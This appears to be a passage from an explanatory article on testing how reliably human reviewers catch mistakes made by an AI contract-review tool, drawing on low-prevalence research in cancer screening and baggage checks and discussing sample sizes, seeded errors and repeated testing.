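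Comparing two displays takes more wrong verdicts than testing one. If reviewers catch 50 per cent of errors with one display and 70 per cent with the other, a test needs about 93 wrong verdicts per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 50 and 60 per cent, it needs nearly 390 per display.

These figures assume that all decisions are independent, but decisions made by the same person aren't. If each reviewer judges *k* wrong verdicts and the correlation between one person's results is *ρ*, then *n* decisions are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Eight reviewers who judge 12 wrong verdicts each make 96 decisions. With a correlation of 0.1, these are equivalent to about 46 independent decisions, and the margin grows from 10 to 14 points. More reviewers with fewer verdicts each would give a better estimate. The test also needs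 many different errors, because having 96 people judge the deletion verdict wouldn't show whether reviewers catch other errors.

### When errors are rare

A test with many wrong verdicts can overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in everyday work, because people miss more of what they rarely see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in cancer screening and baggage checks. Targets appear in well under 1 per cent of cases in those settings, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

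*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compares two readings of mammograms from the same 758 women, half of whom had cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had called back 61 per cent of the women with cancer and 2 per cent of the healthy ones. When three other radiologists read the images as a set, they called back 81 per cent and 33 per cent. Nobody had told them how common cancer was in the set, but they probably noticed. They also lacked the women's earlier images and medical details, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference.

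Other experiments also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers when 1 per cent of cases had one but found the same cancers when half did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

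A second reviewer may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1 per cent of those, and a majority vote of seven people seemed to miss even more. Voting helps when most people are right, but here most people made the same error of missing cancerous cells.

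All these people were searching images, and reviewing contracts may be different. Still, a test in which 30 per cent of verdicts are wrong probably overstates both the detection rate and the wrongful overturning rate for a tool that errs 5 per cent of the time. The cost calculation uses rates from such a test, so real reviewers would probably leave more errors uncorrected and overturn fewer correct verdicts than it predicts.

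A company with enough reviewers can avoid the problem by keeping errors at their natural frequency. If 20 people each reviewed 96 verdicts, 5 per cent of them wrong, the test would contain 96 errors in total and take each person about an hour at the CSIRO pace. A smaller company could give half its reviewers a set with 5 per cent errors and the other half a set with 20 per cent, to see whether the error rate changes how they review.

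The order of the steps may matter more when errors are rare. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reviews evidence that people looking for rare cancers miss more of them, and raise more false alarms, when a detection aid is wrong. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers, and raised no more false alarms, if they searched the image before the aid showed its marks. This supports testing a version of the screen that asks for the lawyer's own answer first.

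### How seeded errors can mislead

Invented errors are often too easy to spot, so test errors should arise in the same way as the tool's own mistakes. To produce an error like the one on deletion, the company could remove an annex from the agreement, run the tool on the rest, and show reviewers the resulting verdict, justification and highlights beside the complete agreement. Because the tool writes the justification, nobody has to make up a deceptive one, and it will be as fluent as usual.

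The measured detection rate also depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of misread clauses and 30 per cent of overlooked annexes. A test with equal numbers of both gives a detection rate of 60 per cent. If four-fifths of the tool's real errors are overlooked annexes and the rest are misread clauses, reviewers would catch only 42 per cent in real use. The company can correct for this by measuring the detection rate for each type separately and weighting it by that type's share of real errors.

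Reviewers who see an obvious mistake on the first page will distrust everything after it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a simulated test with 27 radiologists that avoided this by starting with ten mammograms on which the AI's suggestion was always right. The AI was then wrong on 12 of the next 40. Experience only partly protected the radiologists from these errors. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 per cent with right suggestions to 19.8 per cent with wrong ones among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

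Seeding errors into live work also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a rare letter among similar ones. Adding 50 known targets, with feedback after each, to 250 ordinary trials made the students better at finding the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. With two kinds of target, however, the benefit went mainly to the kind the researchers planted more often. Lawyers who regularly meet seeded misquotations may therefore get better at spotting misquotations but not at noticing a missing annex.

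The evidence is mixed on whether this extra vigilance is worth having. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also raised false alarms. Epping and colleagues varied the share of cancerous cells among the known-answer images used to give feedback on a medical labelling platform. When that share was half instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, where the share stayed at a fifth. A company that seeds live work therefore has to choose the seeding rate deliberately and keep it constant between measurements.

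Seeded verdicts must also never reach a real decision, so the software should reveal and correct each one before the reviewer can approve the document.

### Repeating the test

A result from the first week may not hold after six months, because practice changes how much help reviewers need and a long run of correct verdicts from the tool can make them less careful. Published research offers little guidance on this. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, most measured a single session and 20 used lay people.

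Many countries require airport security to use software that projects images of fictitious weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training, according to Becker and colleagues. A legal department could similarly give its reviewers a short test every few months, and another whenever the vendor changes the model or the interface.

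Each round needs new documents, because reviewers remember the old ones and talk about them. Peh and colleagues recommend building test items from a template, so that the details change but the features that make an item hard stay the same. For the deletion error, the next version could change the supplier, the storage period and the wording. Moving the retention rule from an annex to a definition would be riskier, because it could make the rule easier or harder to find.

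Between tests, experts can recheck a random sample of verdicts that reviewers accepted. If 6 out of 200 are wrong, about 3 per cent of accepted verdicts contain an uncaught error, though the true figure could be roughly 1 to 6 per cent. Seeding does not affect this estimate. In the tests themselves, with 96 independent decisions on wrong verdicts in each round, a change in the detection rate of less than about 14 percentage points could be chance, so the company should repeat a disappointing round before it blames the reviewers or replaces the tool.
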